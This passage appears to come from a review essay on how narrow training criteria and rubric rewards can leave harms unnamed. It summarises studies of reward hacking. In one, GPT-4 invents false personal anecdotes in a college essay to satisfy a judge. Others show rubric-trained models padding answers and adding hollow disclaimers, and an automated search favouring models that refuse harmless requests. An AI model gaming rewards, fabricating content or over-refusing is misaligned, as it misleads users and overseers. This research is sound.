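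Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, go further and argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's original weights alone and training a small add-on. The add-on's size depends on a setting called rank. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. One student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when training and testing used the same system prompt, but only 12.9% when the test had no system prompt, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

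This is a serious limit on the results from open models, since van der Weijden and colleagues and Zhao and Zhong also used LoRA. It's unclear whether the same limit applies to the paraphrase results, because Gisler and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 nano through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains its models.

In all these experiments, the researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose and never asked it to repair a flaw. The experiments show that a trait can survive filters that inspect the content of training data, but they give no evidence that revision caused the trait or made it easier to pass on.

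The teacher and student also began as the same model. Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence for transfer between different models as mixed, and in the one positive case they cite, the text still contained traces of the trait. Self-revision often involves a shared starting model too, because developers use a model's revisions to train that model or a close relative. In Constitutional AI, developers trained a pretrained model on revisions written by a helpful model, which had started from a similar pretrained model.

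If such a transfer happened, neither a broader critique nor a better filter would catch it, because both examine only the text. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote which data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. For revised targets, this would mean testing the model that writes the revisions for harms its instructions don't name, before anyone trains on its answers.

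## What happens when a narrow criterion becomes the reward?

A model trained on revised answers learns from a fixed set of texts, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps writing new answers during training. A program gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The model can therefore find answers that were not in the training data, including some that raise the score without improving the quality it is supposed to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

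Training a model on a narrow criterion can worsen flaws that the criterion doesn't name. If the reward doesn't measure a flaw, training does nothing to limit it, and if the flaw helps an answer meet the criterion, training reinforces it. The evidence comes from harmful conversation, student essays, medical and science questions, and safety tests.

### The second stage of Constitutional AI

In the second stage of Constitutional AI, the model trained to imitate revised answers writes two answers to each provocative prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two answers labelled A and B, and one principle for choosing between them. One such principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the feedback model assigns to A and B become the label for the pair.

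Bai and colleagues produced one of these comparisons for each provocative prompt and mixed them with comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. They trained a preference model on the mixture and used its scores for individual answers as the reward. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than both the first-stage model and a model trained on people's judgements of harm.

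With too much training, however, the assistant could become overly harsh in its replies to harmful prompts, or add stock reassurance to most of them. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one overtrained model correctly said no, explained why the idea is harmful, and then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The preference model had probably learned to reward kind words whether or not they fitted the question, because they make an answer look friendlier in a comparison.

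Bai and colleagues tried several remedies and judged them mostly by reading the answers. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, which in effect named a previously unnamed flaw. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it was usually almost certain of its choice, so they also limited the probabilities used as labels to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

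Another remedy was the random draw from 16 principles, which the researchers call ensembling. The feedback model still applied only one principle to each pair, so any averaging happened when the preference model learned from many pairs. If the preference model fits its labels well, its probability that A is better than B should approach

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} p_k(A \succ B)$$

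where p_k is the feedback model's probability under principle k. This averaging weakens the quirks of any one principle, but it also weakens a warning that only one principle gives. Suppose one principle gives the safer answer 95% and the other 15 give it 50%. The average is about 53%, so the reward for the safer answer is only slightly higher. If no principle covers the harm, the average is 50%, unless the feedback model objects to the harm anyway. Broad principles make both cases less likely.

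### Rising scores without retraining

A score can also diverge from quality when nobody retrains the model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each revise 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of the model acted as judge, scoring each essay out of ten on qualities such as grammar, depth and style and suggesting improvements. Another copy rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times.

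They also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to mark the essays using the same rubric. Three people marked each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then climbed and levelled off, while the human marks fell in the last round. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which read each essay with no record of earlier rounds, gave marks close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the loop, not simply from using a model as the judge.

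The gap also depended on how many earlier rounds the two copies saw. The author and the judge each got either one or three. When both got the same number, the judge's marks diverged from the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though with 23 essays per condition a smaller gap could have gone undetected. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 had a milder version of the problem. Its marks were too high in the middle rounds, but the human marks rose in the later ones.

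One GPT-4 run shows how a revision can satisfy a rubric by adding a fault. The judge's marks for an essay about happiness averaged 6.4 at the start and reached ten on every item after three revisions. During those revisions, the judge's feedback called for personal anecdotes. The next version described a lonely semester during the writer's college years, and the one after that added a wise friend called Lisa. Neither story was in the earlier drafts, and the first was almost certainly untrue because the essay was for a college application. The judge praised the "personal touch". The rubric didn't mention truth, so a person marking with it would have had no reason to object either.

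In this experiment people and models scored the same qualities, but a test of spillover has to score something else as well. Pan and colleagues describe a study by a different team, led by Alexander Pan, in which models repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement and the tweets became more toxic. That team used simulated readers, but its result is close to the problem of unnamed harms, since a harm got worse as the loop optimised one quality.

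### Training on a rubric

Rubrics make it possible to use reinforcement learning on questions that have no single right answer. Each question gets its own list of criteria, and a judge decides whether an answer meets each one. If g_k is 1 when the answer meets criterion k and 0 when it doesn't, and w_k is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The model typically writes 16 answers to the same question. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

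Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. They separately measured two ways the reward can mislead. The judge can give credit for a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric can omit something important even when the judge applies it correctly.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

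To find wrongly awarded credit, Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) check the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

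The cases where a judge wrongly gave credit fell into three groups of similar size. In 36%, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted the right topic in place of the exact claim. Both judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other judge.

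*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested the second kind of error directly. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training on medical questions and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. Some required content may have survived the editing, but the rates are too high for that to be the main explanation. These rates also fit the earlier finding that judges of medical notes often overlook missing facts.

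Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge score each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The answer gets the lowest of the three scores as its credit for that criterion. The reward also depends on whether the whole answer is supported, relevant, coherent and concise, so it covers some faults that the question's own criteria leave out. Compared with ordinary rubric training, the method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points. This gain doesn't show how much the whole-answer scores contributed.

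### When the rubric leaves the fault out

A better judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how the original model and the medical model they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B answered 500 questions. The three strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

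The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model improved only on completeness, and its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content.

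The rubrics included correctness but gave it only 3.6% of the weight on average, compared with 49.4% for stating specific facts. With these weights, an answer could lose all the credit for correctness and still score higher overall by gaining a tenth of the credit for specific facts.

Answers can meet more safety-disclaimer criteria without becoming safer. The share of these criteria that the answers met, typically by advising the user to see a doctor, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the safety rating fell slightly. In the warfarin example, a rubric that rewards the advice to ring the clinic would bring that advice back, but the answer could still recommend a double dose.

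The fall in factual correctness doesn't show that the model became less accurate claim by claim. The judges' instructions based this rating on the number of false claims, not the proportion. As the answers met more of the criteria for including content, the number of false claims tended to rise, but the error rate hardly changed. The rise may still matter to a patient who acts on one false claim, however many true ones surround it.

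Even without the rubric, the judges had a list of five general qualities, and they could have missed a harm outside that list, such as bias. No people compared the answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, the same model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.316 during training. So whether the trained model is better depends partly on how much a reader values completeness over brevity.

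Both sources of error seem to matter, since training with the better judge removed most of the loss in overall quality but not all of it. According to GPT-5.4's ratings, the loss shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the same model without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But in the medical run with the better judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end, even though the judges without rubrics preferred the original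 model. Because the gap only measures how well the model has learned the rubric, it cannot reveal faults that the rubric omits.

### Can hiding some criteria protect an unwritten one?

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, suggest hiding a random part of each rubric at every training step. A model can then rely less on a cheap trick that satisfies one criterion, because that criterion will often be missing. All 16 answers in a group face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable:

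$$\tilde{R}(y; m) = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, g_k(y)}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

Here y is the answer, and m_k is 1 if the program keeps criterion k and 0 if it hides it.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each model's answers to different questions against their full rubrics. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the largest model, as percentages. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

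| Criteria hidden | Medical: best | Medical: late | Science: best | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria made little difference to the best score but reduced the later decline, though even with half the criteria hidden the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary medical run at its peak would have given a higher score than the late average, whatever share of the criteria was hidden, but a developer needs an independent judge to know when the run has peaked. Hiding 60% of the criteria made the late medical score slightly worse than hiding none. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting.

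Many rubrics have several criteria that measure the same thing, so a trick can still raise the reward when one of them is hidden. Yang and colleagues therefore tried hiding similar criteria together. This raised the late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points more than hiding the same share of criteria at random.

None of this directly protects a criterion that nobody wrote. If answer B meets every written criterion that answer A meets, B scores at least as high as A whichever criteria the program hides. An invented rubric for the warfarin question might have four equally weighted criteria: the answer contains no insults, gives a definite instruction, explains the risk of clotting, and mentions the clinic. A safe answer that meets all of these except explaining the risk of clotting scores 0.75. An answer that recommends a double dose scores 1 if it meets all four. The two answers tie if the program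 hides the clotting criterion, and the dangerous answer scores higher if it hides any other.

Yang and colleagues' own analysis leads to the same conclusion. Let u_i be the weighted score of answer i minus the average for its group, and let f be the share of criteria hidden. Averaged over all the random choices,

$$\mathbb{E}_m[u_i(m)] = (1-f)\,u_i$$

Hiding criteria makes the signal noisier, but on average it only shrinks every criterion's contribution by the same factor. A criterion that was never written down therefore still contributes nothing.

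Dropout could still help indirectly, if the trick that satisfies the written criteria also causes a flaw they don't name. Late in training on the full science rubrics, the answers all ran to the length limit and were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists. Models trained with dropout wrote more varied answers. Less padding would make an answer more concise even if the rubric never mentioned concision. But Yang and colleagues always scored answers against written rubrics. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, they never asked judges to compare answers without one. Their results show that the benefit carries over to new questions with new criteria, but not whether it extends to faults that neither set of rubrics mentions.

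### Automated researchers and ten measured failures

Rewards can also guide the search for training methods. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from work for Anthropic's fellows programme, describes teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to reduce one of ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy or social bias, in a small open model. The agents proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes and received a score, then repeated this for up to 48 hours.

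Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For benchmark b, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed, then combined the results as a geometric mean:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}, \qquad S = \Big(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\Big)^{1/n}$$

The overall score S is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a large gain on one benchmark can't make up for a failure on another. All ten teams succeeded by this measure. On the seven failures for which human researchers had also proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one, although the humans had no chance to refine theirs.

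The researchers checked for overfitting with a benchmark the agents never saw and an automated audit, in which another model invents new scenarios and talks to the trained model over several turns. The leading methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the selected methods did better in nearly all the audits. These checks show that the improvements were not limited to particular tests, but each tested for the same failure the team was trying to fix.

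Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When one team optimised for a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. The same method lowered performance on one related test and hardly improved it on another.

Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following to look for damage elsewhere. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, and the check could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Still, a fall in every run suggests a real decline that the check was too insensitive to detect.

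The researchers point out that, in these runs, a method that fixed one failure could have caused another without the score reflecting it. They therefore ran further searches on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, using an audit that scored ten kinds of harm together. For GLM-4-32B, 116 of 340 trained versions improved on all ten. Helpfulness with dangerous tasks, which should have gone down, went up in 135 of the 340.

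The clearest side effect was more refusals of harmless requests. The highest-scoring version of GLM-4-32B earned 48.0 points, compared with 21.6 for the best version that passed every check. That highest-scoring version was safer on nine of the ten harms, but the program rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. The researchers had expected this shortcut and added a check for it. Without that check, the search would have chosen the version that refused more.

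They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent had to improve all ten of the original failures together without making any significantly worse. After about 60 hours, its best version scored 65% on the audit, close to the released model's 72%.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and describe these tests as only proxies for how models misbehave in real use. They acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they didn't measure, and they didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A model that scores better on ten known failures is therefore not necessarily better aligned overall.
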